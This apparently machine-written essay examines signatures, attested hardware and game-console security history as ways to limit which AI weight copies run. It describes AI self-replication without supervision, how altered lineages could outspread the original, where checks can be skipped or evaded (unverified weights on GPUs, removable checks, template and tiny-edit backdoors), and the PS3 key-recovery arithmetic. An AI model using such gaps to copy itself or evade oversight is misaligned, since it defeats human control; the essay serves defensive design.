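# Signed weights and trusted hardware as limits on which AI copies may run

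## Copy authority, signatures and roots of trust

An AI model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and a program that computes with them. Anyone who has both and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and each running copy is called an instance. Copy authority is the power to decide which weights may run, where, and in how many copies. A developer has this power as long as it keeps its weight file secret. Security engineers have built stronger tools for other purposes, including digital signatures, chips that start only approved software, and protocols that let one machine check another remotely. These tools might let a society with very many AI instances ensure that only authorized weights run.

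### The replication problem

An AI agent that can use a computer's file system can copy its own weight file and start a new instance from it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only when an agent deploys its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision.

Exact copying does not by itself change what a population of AIs is like. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its file replicates but does not evolve, because evolution needs differences that offspring inherit. Those differences appear when something alters the weights between one copy and the next. Random mutation worked poorly when Hintze tried it in populations of tiny language models that mutated their own weights while copying them. The populations broke down, switched their mutation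 off, or adapted a little and stalled. Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of data, is a more plausible source of inherited differences in large models. Hintze discusses a lineage that copies its weights and fine-tunes each copy, but did not test one.

Variants that copy themselves more will spread, no matter who altered them. Suppose the original version doubles in number every month and an altered version triples. The ratio of altered to original copies grows by a factor of 1.5 each month, so a variant that starts as one instance in a million outnumbers the original after 35 months. This happens even if the variant has no goal of taking over. Surplus copies of the unaltered weights are a milder problem, since they use hardware that nobody granted them and may run unsupervised.

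In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list a future of Darwinian spread as one possibility among several, and argue that digital error correction could keep a detailed specification of values exact for millions or even billions of years. A stored file can therefore stay fixed even if the instances started from it drift as they learn. One answer they discuss for that drift is to reset instances often to a tested state. The proposed remedy uses this stability by keeping one protected master version of the weights, making every permitted instance from it, and letting no instance serve as the source of further copies. The master version corresponds to an animal's germ cells, which carry genes to the next generation, and the working instances correspond to its body cells, whose lines end when the animal dies.

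Such a rule must be enforced where the weights start to run. For large models, this happens on the accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor (GPU) built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

### From power-on to a loaded model

Limiting which copies may run relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 scheme, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes hashing as a way to detect a loss of integrity and signing as a way to authenticate.

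A signature is only as reliable as the checker's record of whose public key is whose. A forger can send a false file with their own public key, and the signature will verify under that key. Certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular party, address this problem. They form chains that end in a root certificate, which the checker must already have.

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU of the company's Hopper generation, uses secure boot, in which each stage of start-up runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. The factory burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor runs independently of the host computer and completes its own start-up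 before the host's driver loads. The driver then sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware (the low-level software inside a device), with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which authenticates and starts the larger package that manages the GPU.

Nothing on the chip checks the read-only memory where the sequence began. That memory and the fused key are part of the root of trust, the component whose correctness all later checks depend on. One definition on NIST's *roots of trust* glossary page is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Under the ISO definition in the *root of trust* entry of AKIT, an Estonian security glossary, the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

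Secure boot leaves gaps even when the root of trust is sound. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists three: signed firmware can contain vulnerabilities, the vendor may since have revoked it, and anyone with access to the host can change the GPU's security settings. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that at this stage the host has "implicitly trusted" its hardware vendors, and that confirming they did their part takes a further step.

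That step is remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed statement of what it is and what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. To prevent replay of an old report, the verifier can send an unpredictable number that the device must include in the report it signs.

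On the H100 the verifier runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's own operating system cannot read. Here the TEE is a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues traced what happens next:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the key that signs the GPU's reports, through the chip's identity key, to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
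2. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the attestation report, which holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and checks the signature on it.
4. It downloads the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the records.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and only then will it run programs in confidential mode. NVIDIA engineers explained in Communications of the ACM that hashing every register and all memory for the report was impractical, so they selected high-value registers.

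The chain of checks that starts in read-only memory ends at the firmware and does not cover the weights, so a GPU that has passed every check will still run any weights it receives. Software has to check them instead. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside the protected virtual machine hashes the weights as it loads them and binds the result into the attestation evidence. The verifier can rely on the reported hash because it has already verified the server's code. To handle the large files, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) does the hashing on the GPU itself. The GPU hashes many pieces in parallel, then hashes the results together until a single value remains.

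The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at start-up, and reuses that hash in every later attestation. If a program then altered the weights in memory, the attestations would still carry the old hash. The guarantee therefore also depends on the memory being isolated and on the server code having no way to modify the weights after loading.

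### Authenticating, confining and excluding

People often run together three different jobs that these tools can do.

Authentication shows that a set of weights is the one a named party released. The developer signs a hash of the file, and users check the signature before loading the weights. The OpenSSF Model Signing format is designed for this. The check protects users who want the genuine model from tampered files, but anyone who wants to run a tampered file can skip it. Authentication also does not limit the number of copies, since every exact copy of a genuine file passes the check.

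Confining the weights ensures that they run only on approved machines. The developer distributes them in encrypted form, and a server releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation, a step known as key release. Birkholz and colleagues list protecting machine learning models this way among the standard uses of attestation. A key server can also count the machines it has admitted, so confinement can limit how many machines run the weights as well as which ones. The server enforces these limits by withholding the key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations where nobody looks, so it must have privileges to grant or withhold. If an unencrypted copy leaks, confinement ends permanently, because that copy is an ordinary file that can run without the key.

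Excluding ensures that approved machines run nothing else. It would extend secure boot to the weights, so that weights without a valid signature would not run. Current accelerators do not do this. An administrator can turn off the H100's confidential mode with a software tool and a reset, and the GPU then runs ordinary programs without attestation. With the mode on, the customer still decides which model to load. NVIDIA built the feature to protect customers' code and data from the machine's operator. Restricting the customer is a different aim and harder to specify, because a GPU handles weights like any other data. Checking signatures on programs achieves little if a signed program will accept any weights, so the signed program must itself check the weights.

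Copy authority requires authentication, confinement and exclusion. Without authentication, confinement protects a corrupted file as well as it protects a sound one. Without confinement, any number of copies of the genuine weights can run on machines outside the system. Without exclusion, an altered lineage, fine-tuned from a leaked copy or trained from scratch, can run on the same hardware even if the master version is safe.

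Exclusion also works only if it covers every machine capable of running a competitive model. The faster-copying variant in the earlier example could start in one uncontrolled data center, and perfect enforcement everywhere else would only limit how far it could grow. Hintze judges that the computing power current large models need would make their covert proliferation easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Each gain in efficiency also increases the number of machines to cover, and accelerators sold without a check on weights will keep working for years.

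### The parties behind the guarantee

A verifier that accepts an attestation relies on at least five parties that the protocol does not examine to do their work correctly and honestly.

| Party | What it supplies | What its error or betrayal would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The boot memory, the isolation circuits and the choice of what to measure | A flaw or back door beneath every later check |
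| Factory | Chips that match the design, with identity keys inside | Altered chips, or leaked keys that let outsiders forge attestations |
| Firmware signer | Signatures on the code that the chips will start | Validly signed firmware that skips checks or reports false measurements |
| Key holder | The signature on the master version and the release of decryption keys | Authorized copies of altered weights, or too many copies of the right ones |
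| Verifier | The comparison of reports with reference values | Approval of machines in a bad state |

The factory also belongs on this list. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the process of installing attestation keys can forge evidence. Encrypting those keys as they move through the factory doesn't remove the problem, because the encryption needs its own keys, which someone must already have installed securely. In practice, the first keys in this chain depend on physical protection, which ranges from secure areas within the silicon to locked doors around a building.

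Different organizations fill these roles today, but NVIDIA fills several of them. It designs the H100, signs its firmware and runs the NVIDIA Attestation Suite, which includes a remote verifier, the service that supplies reference values and the service that reports on certificates. Intel offers its own verifier, but Intel's documentation shows that it forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service or uses a local NVIDIA verifier. When the security firm CENSUS tested H100 machines in Google's cloud, the core attestation steps worked as expected, but the firm found firmware trust anchors that no outsider could verify and a signing arrangement that concentrated trust in vendors.

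The remaining separation between chip vendor and cloud operator still has value. The Trusted Computing Group observes that collusion is less likely when the two are separate companies, but the same article notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes two examples of operators' own roots of trust, Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus.

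The protocols do not require the roles to be separated. Birkholz and colleagues state that one entity may hold several at once, in essentially any combination. If one organization holds them all, the device still signs, the verifier still compares, and the key server still releases the key. But the relying party then relies on that organization's claims about itself, rather than on claims from several organizations that each have something to lose by covering for another.

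In the extreme case, a civilization of AIs might run the whole chain, with instances of one master version designing the chips, operating the factories, signing the firmware, holding the keys and verifying the reports. The checks would still catch a stray altered copy, because its hash would not match. They would be much less effective against a fault in the master version, because the designer, signer and verifier would all share it. A copy whose alteration had repaired the fault would still fail the hash check.

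## OpenSSF Model Signing: proving who released a set of weights

Developers can already authenticate weights with free software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the preceding year of work, led by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a separate standard, so that programmers could write compatible tools in any language.

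The project exists because nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have already exploited this weakness in the supply of open models. Insiders can exploit it too, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The library reached version 1.1 in October 2025, though its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still listed it as alpha software. Red Hat offers its own build as a technology preview, last updated in April 2026 according to PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026). In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), project lead Mihai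 Maruseac said that the model-sharing site Kaggle now uses the library to sign models on upload and verify them on its own servers. Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon and was planning a version 2.

### From a folder of files to a signature

A released model is a folder containing the weights, often split over several files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. The signing program hashes each file, lists every path with its hash in a statement, and signs the statement with a secret key. It then saves the statement and signature in a bundle, along with what a checker will need (a public key, or certificates and a log entry). The bundle is one small file beside the model, and the model's own files are unchanged.

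To verify the model, a user's program first checks the signature on the statement and confirms that the signer is the one the user expects. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on Granite, a small IBM model. After someone deletes one configuration file, verification fails with the error "Signature mismatch".

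Signing one list works better than signing each file separately. Red Hat explains that with separate signatures, a user could combine genuine files that don't belong together, and every file would still pass. A list also lets the program hash files in parallel and check only the ones it will use. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list for both reasons.

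The guarantee covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and wrapper code, which people continue to edit. The chat template, the text that surrounds each user message, also affects what a model does. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point to backdoors that attackers place entirely in the template. Copy authority over the weights alone would miss such backdoors.

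A signature can also reveal only changes made after signing. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training and the developer would sign the altered file. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible, and again at publication. Maruseac described interns who corrupted a saved checkpoint, after which someone else's training run restarted from it. Signing every checkpoint would expose that kind of change if the training job verified each one before resuming.

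### A long-lived key or a logged identity

The format does not specify how signers prove who they are. Traditionally, the developer uses one key pair for years. This works on networks with no outside connection, but a thief who copies the secret key can sign altered weights, and users cannot tell those signatures from genuine ones. Keeping such a key safe takes elaborate procedures, like those that protect the DNS root key.

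OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer, who may be a person or an automated training job, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the statement, then records the signature and certificate in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from without being noticed. The bundle includes proof of this entry. Because the log shows when the model was signed, users can still verify it long after the certificate has expired.

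The log's main benefit is exposing signatures the organization never intended. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this helps an organization catch a rogue insider who releases models in its name. The insider can still produce a valid signature, but users' programs will reject it unless it appears in the log, where colleagues can find it. Signing with a stolen long-lived key leaves no such record. However, altered weights will pass every check until someone notices the unintended signature, so Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

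Signers who use Sigstore rely on the login provider, the certificate authority and the log operator instead of their own key storage, and any of the three can fail. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw the company found in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which short-lived certificates are supposed to prevent.

### The cost of hashing every byte

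A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A machine can hash it in 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. If the machine loads the model once a day, hashing takes about 0.1% of its time.

Reaching that speed requires hashing in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, sequentially on a CPU took up to 26 seconds. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 0.25 GB per second, and 1 TB would take more than an hour. Hashing in parallel on a GPU made authentication up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline.

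The time hashing adds also depends on when it happens. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed the delivery of a 140 GB file, which took 2,220 seconds without any check. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash faster than the disk and network could deliver. Hashing it after the download added 53%, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

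An operator who finds even this too slow could check a random sample. Suppose the developer signs a list of hashes for 1-megabyte blocks, so that a 1 TB model has a million of them. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of the blocks, the probability that *k* random checks all miss is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% altered and 300 checks, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checks find an altered block about 95% of the time. Smaller changes are much harder to find:

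| Altered blocks, out of 1,000,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 5 | 0.15% | about 451,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

Liu and Tsai give the general rule that, to keep the same chance of detection, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the total number of blocks divided by the number altered. An attacker may need to alter very little. Liu and Tsai edited a single row, far less than one megabyte, of the table that represents words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

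Sampling works better when many machines receive the same altered file and pool their results. If 2,000 machines each check a different random 300 blocks, the chance that at least one finds any of five altered blocks rises to 95%. Pooling doesn't help if an attacker alters the copy on only one machine. A full hash catches both cases and takes less than two minutes at 10 GB per second, so there is little reason to sample.

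### Which descendants count as authorized

People often run a modified version of the model its developer signed. They may quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware), fine-tune it, or merge its weights with another model's. Each of these changes produces new files with new hashes, so the original signature doesn't cover them. CoSAI says that whoever makes the new version must sign it.

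That new signature shows who made the version, but not whether it was faithfully derived from the original. A dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. In principle, an outsider can check a quantized version by repeating the conversion from the signed original weights and comparing the results bit for bit. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to do this.

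The missing details can be as small as whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which changes the rounding and therefore some of the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai supplied this setting and the exact recipe for four repositories, seven of eight files came out identical on ordinary x86 processors. One compiler flag made results agree across the types of machine they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. Quantization could therefore become easy to check, but publishers would also have to release their calibration data, which Liu and Tsai could not recreate exactly. Even then, repeating the conversion would not catch a developer who had prepared the original weights so that the model would misbehave only after quantization.

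Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because an outsider would have to repeat the training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that random steps and hardware-specific optimizations complicate this. Some fine-tuning leaves the original file unchanged and puts the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, that the program applies when it runs the model. The original weights still pass their check even though the combined model may behave quite differently, so a signature scheme has to cover the combination as well as its parts.

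Version 2 of the format should let signers state how models are related, for instance that model B is a quantization of model A. OpenSSF wants to keep all the statements about a model in one file, but the developers have not settled on a layout. Their first proposal put each statement on its own line, which would have let anyone delete a line. A signed statement is still only its signer's claim, and CoSAI leaves each user to decide whose claims to accept.

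For a society that wants every instance to come from one master version, that decision matters most. The strictest rule is to authorize only exact hashes on a central list. The holder of the master key would then have to approve every quantized and fine-tuned version, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* considers a deployment with 10,000 variants. It is routine to hash that many files, but not to judge whether each fine-tuned version still has the intended values. Letting approved specialists sign derived versions themselves would spread the work, but any one of them could then authorize an altered lineage, and its copies would pass every check.

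Withdrawing approval is difficult too. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older version that the same developer signed, and the signature will verify. To catch this, the user has to specify the expected model and version as well as the signer.

### Checking is voluntary

Signing has no effect unless someone checks the signature. An attacker can delete the signature file, and the programs that load models will still load the model without it. Kliukovkin has proposed letting KServe, a widely used system for running models in data centers, refuse to start a model if its signature is missing or the check fails for any reason. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. At that time, publishers were signing models, but the people who ran them had to set up checks by hand. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, the software libraries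 developers use to build and run most large models, will one day verify weights before loading them.

Even then, an operator who prefers an altered model could remove the check, and the unsigned weights would run just as well. Preventing this would require hardware that runs only signed code, as game consoles do, or chips that check the models themselves.

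## Game consoles: hardware that runs only signed code

Console makers have spent more than twenty years building machines that should run only software the maker has signed. Current accelerators do not provide this kind of exclusion for weights, but console makers attempt it on tens of millions of machines that sit in their attackers' homes. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports Tony Chen of Microsoft explaining that companies sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten a company's survival. Unlike a PC's defences, which protect the owner from outsiders, a console's defences have to work against the owner.

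Console owners used to defeat these restrictions quickly. At a hackers' congress in December 2010, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) reported in *Console Hacking 2010* that it took one month to hack Nintendo's Wii, four to hack the original Xbox and twelve to hack the Xbox 360. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, conceded that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, and presented the Xbox One as a break with that history.

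### What a signature check leaves open

Early consoles checked the cartridge or disc, then ran whatever program was on it. The original Xbox of 2001 was one of the first to check the program itself, according to Prado's *Breaking the console*. A small hidden boot program decrypted and verified a bootloader, which did the same for the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checked the signature on each game.

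The early Xbox chain did not protect signed programs from malicious data. Prado describes several signed Xbox games that failed to check the length of saved-game files. An oversized file overwrote neighbouring memory, and the console ran code that the attacker had put in the file. Because Xbox games ran with the kernel's full privileges, one flawed game could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The Wii had a similar flaw, which attackers exploited by giving the horse in a Zelda game a very long name. An accelerator that checks programs but not weights has a wider gap, because it accepts unsigned weights by design.

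A flawed release keeps its valid signature even after the maker fixes the flaw in a new one, just as a superseded AI model does. *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012) describes how the Xbox 360 addressed this problem in hardware. Each kernel update permanently burned some of the chip's fuses, and the console compared the fuses with the version of the kernel it was about to start, so an older kernel no longer matched.

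Attackers got around this by editing an old kernel so that it appeared current, but they still had to pass one check on a 16-byte value. The console took about 2,200 microseconds longer to reject a guess that was partly right, so they could find the value one byte at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses, whereas guessing all 16 bytes at once could take up to 256^16, a 39-digit number. The leak came from an ordinary routine for comparing two values, while Microsoft's fuses and cryptography worked as intended.

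### PlayStation 3: a secret number used twice

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 with signed and encrypted software, isolated processor cores for sensitive work, and a hypervisor (a layer of software beneath the operating system). Its security was not broken until 2010, when a device plugged into the USB port took over the operating system. The device left the hypervisor intact, but pirated games ran because, as bushing and colleagues found, the hypervisor did not help enforce signatures.

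The group then moved on to lower levels of the system. The isolated cores decrypted programs for the operating system without checking whether the operating system had been tampered with, so an attacker who controlled it could have any program decrypted. One of the loaders that ran on those cores also had a bug. When it read the list of software for which Sony had withdrawn approval, it copied as many bytes as the list itself specified. The group used a list with a false length to overwrite the loader's memory and obtain its decryption keys.

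All this opened the console but did not yet let anyone sign software as Sony. For that the group examined the signatures, which Sony made with ECDSA, a standard scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer has a permanent secret key *d*, and picks a new secret random number *k* for each signature. Let *z* be the hash of the file, treated as a number. The signer computes a number *r* from *k* by a curve operation that nobody knows how to reverse in practice, and then computes

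s = (z + r·d) / k mod n

where *n* is a public prime number. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, and dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. With n = 23, for example, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Anyone can see *z*, *r* and *s*, but one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, does not give away either. Suppose, though, that the signer uses the same *k* for two files. Then *r* is also the same, and there are two equations for the two unknowns:

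s₁ = (z₁ + r·d) / k mod n

s₂ = (z₂ + r·d) / k mod n

Subtracting one from the other removes *d*, leaving s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k. Rearranging gives *k*, and putting *k* back into the equation for s₁ gives the secret key:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r mod n

To illustrate the calculation with toy numbers, let n = 23 and r = 9, and let the two files have hashes z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 11 and signatures s₁ = 18 and s₂ = 1.

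- For *k*, the top of the fraction is 4 − 11 = −7, which is 16 mod 23, and the bottom is 18 − 1 = 17. The inverse of 17 is 19, and 16 × 19 = 304, so **k = 5**.
- For *d*, the top is 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which is 17 mod 23. The inverse of 9 is 18, and 17 × 18 = 306, so **d = 7**.

The attacker can now sign any file. For a new file with hash 2, s = (2 + 9 × 7)/5 = 13, and the real signer would have produced the same pair, (9, 13), with the same *k*. With n = 23, anyone could find *d* by trying every possibility. A real *n* has dozens of digits, so trying every possible *d* is infeasible, but the algebra above is no harder.

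Prado writes that Sony used the same number *k* in every signature. In the discussion *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures* (Grieu, 2010), a contributor relayed a more exact finding, that each signing key had its own fixed *k*. Either way, an attacker needed only two signatures under one key to recover it. Contributors also pointed out that even when *k* doesn't repeat, an attacker with enough signatures can recover the key if a few bits of each *k* are predictable. Many later implementations compute *k* from the secret key and the file's hash, so different files get different values without a random source.

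The consoles had verified every signature correctly. The error was in Sony's signing process. A simple test would have exposed it, because signatures made with the same *k* have the same *r*, but Sony evidently never ran that test or never acted on it. Outsiders could see the error only after breaking the console's encryption.

SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that the hacker George Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key four days after the talk. Anyone could then sign code as if they were Sony. Sony had sold more than 35 million consoles by the time bushing and colleagues announced their talk. A company can normally replace a stolen key by telling its devices to stop accepting it, but the group's list of the PlayStation 3's boot stages shows that Sony could neither update nor revoke the two lowest loaders. Sony sued and made its newer software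 harder to analyse. In March 2012, DeBusschere and McCambridge still counted every PlayStation 3 sold up to the end of 2011 as vulnerable.

If a society of AIs relied on a single key to authorize weights, whoever found the same kind of mistake could authorize an altered lineage to run on every chip.

### Xbox One: relying on a single piece of silicon

Chen's team assumed that an owner could replace or imitate any component outside the main processor chip, including the flash storage, hard drive and memory. The design relied only on what was inside the chip, because its 28-nanometre features were too small for an owner to alter cheaply. By 3mdeb's account, the team aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, and did not try to stop attackers who could spend thousands of dollars on semiconductor makers' laboratory tools.

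A small security processor on the chip starts before the main processors and checks everything they will run. Its first instructions come from a boot ROM, a program fixed in the silicon at manufacture. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the ROM at about 64 kilobytes, of which about 19 are executable code. That is short enough to review line by line, and Microsoft reviewed it heavily. Nobody has publicly reported a software bug in it.

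The boot ROM verified two signatures on the next stage, one using RSA and one using elliptic curves, so a repeat of Sony's mistake would have exposed only one of the two keys an attacker needed. Memory protection confined each part of the boot program to its own region, so an attacker who hijacked one part could not reach the others. The ROM also paused for random lengths of time, which made it hard to know when a given instruction would run. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* counts 37 pauses, which accounted for about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions run at start-up. Microsoft had disabled the interfaces that engineers normally use to watch a chip at work, and error-correcting codes protected the instructions.

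The design also restricted access to the keys. According to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a hobbyist reference work, only code on the security processor could use certain keys, and the main operating system had to request decryption from that processor. A key common to all consoles was available only during the boot ROM stage.

Microsoft could replace every layer of the Xbox One's software above the boot ROM, but not the boot ROM itself. It signed the firmware, hypervisor and kernel separately and tied them to keys that changed between versions. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that breaking one version therefore gave an attacker no way to decrypt or run the next.

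### Bliss: correct code, executed wrongly

Even if a device's code has no bugs, an attacker who holds the device can disturb the circuits that run it. This is called fault injection. For example, briefly changing a chip's supply voltage can make it skip or garble an instruction. Console hackers have used fault injection since the 1980s, when some makers of unlicensed Nintendo cartridges used a voltage spike to disable the chip that checked for a licence. In 2011, the Reset Glitch Hack made the Xbox 360 skip a hash comparison, so that it started a modified bootloader.

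In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, a fault injection attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM. It needs two faults in the same start-up. The first makes the security processor skip the step that turns on memory protection. The second comes later, while the processor is copying data from flash storage, which the owner can rewrite, and makes the processor run that data as a program. With memory protection off, the attacker's program can then take full control. All this happens before the ROM has checked any signature on the next boot stage, so stronger signatures would not have prevented the attack.

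Each fault works about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both work together in about 1 in 10,000 attempts. A failed attempt only restarts the console, so the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.9999^*N*, which is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for 30,000. At an illustrative rate of one attempt per second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours and 30,000 take a little over eight.

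Those odds apply only to someone who already knows how to time the faults. Finding the right timing took millions of restarts, and Gaasedelen first had to build instruments to infer from faint electrical signals what the chip was doing. The CyberSec Guru reports that the restarts wore out several storage chips. The difficulty of this work kept the console closed for years, but later attackers can use the results without repeating it.

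Schneier (2026) noted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attack lets the Xbox One run unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt its games and firmware. Microsoft cannot repair the affected machines because an update changes software that loads after the boot ROM, and by then the attacker is in control.

According to The CyberSec Guru, the attack is known to affect only the original 2013 model, not the later One S or One X. Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. Its slides, *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), list protection against physical glitches among the One X's features, and The CyberSec Guru says the company had turned on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014. Gaasedelen suspects that the logic that reads those detectors may also be vulnerable to a fault, but has not shown this. Microsoft could improve later chips, but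 the consoles it had already sold remained vulnerable.

### One key or one machine at a time

One person with Sony's signing key could sign and publish a program that would run on other people's consoles without any hardware changes. Bliss requires physical work on each console. A defender protecting a million machines would much prefer to face an attack like Bliss, because the number of compromised machines grows only as fast as people can reach and modify them.

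Other breaks fall between these two. The boot ROM of the first Nintendo Switch contained an ordinary software bug that researchers disclosed in 2018. An attacker has to connect to each console but doesn't need precise timing, and Nintendo could fix the bug only in new chips. Software attacks on the PlayStation 5 reach many machines at once, but Sony can patch them. In September 2026 hackers released one that worked on system versions 7.00 to 13.60, and *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) describes the patches Sony released in response.

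| Break | Reach | Remedy for machines already sold |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 signing keys, 2010 | Every console that accepted the keys, by software alone | Partial, since Sony could not replace the lowest loaders |
| First Nintendo Switch boot ROM, 2018 | Every console with the original chip, with a connection to each | None |
| Xbox One "Bliss", 2026 | 2013 models, with physical work on each | None |
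| PlayStation 5 jailbreak, 2026 | Consoles on the affected system versions, by software alone | An update, if the owner installs it |

A physical attack on one console can affect others if they all share a secret. Andrew Huang recovered the original Xbox's hidden boot program by tapping a connection inside one console that carried the code unencrypted. The key material in that program let other people write replacement boot software. Chen's team had learned from this, and confined the Xbox One's common key to the boot ROM stage, but Bliss takes control during that same stage. Running unsigned code still requires modifying each console, but modifying one is enough to decrypt firmware that Microsoft encrypted for all of them.

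Shared secrets can also leak without any published attack. TechSpot's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild* reports that keys from the earliest stage of the console's boot process have appeared online. Keys that only decrypt or verify code do not let anyone sign new code, but they can help people study the boot software and look for flaws.

The same distinction matters for AI weights. Suppose a million accelerators run only authorized weights, and an attacker breaks one of them. Exclusion has failed on only that chip, which can now run an altered model. But confinement could fail completely, because every chip that runs the master version has to decrypt it at some point, so any one of them can leak it. Giving each chip its own key prevents the attacker from impersonating other chips and lets the authority cut off the broken one, but it doesn't remove the risk of a leak.

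### What twelve years of resistance would be worth

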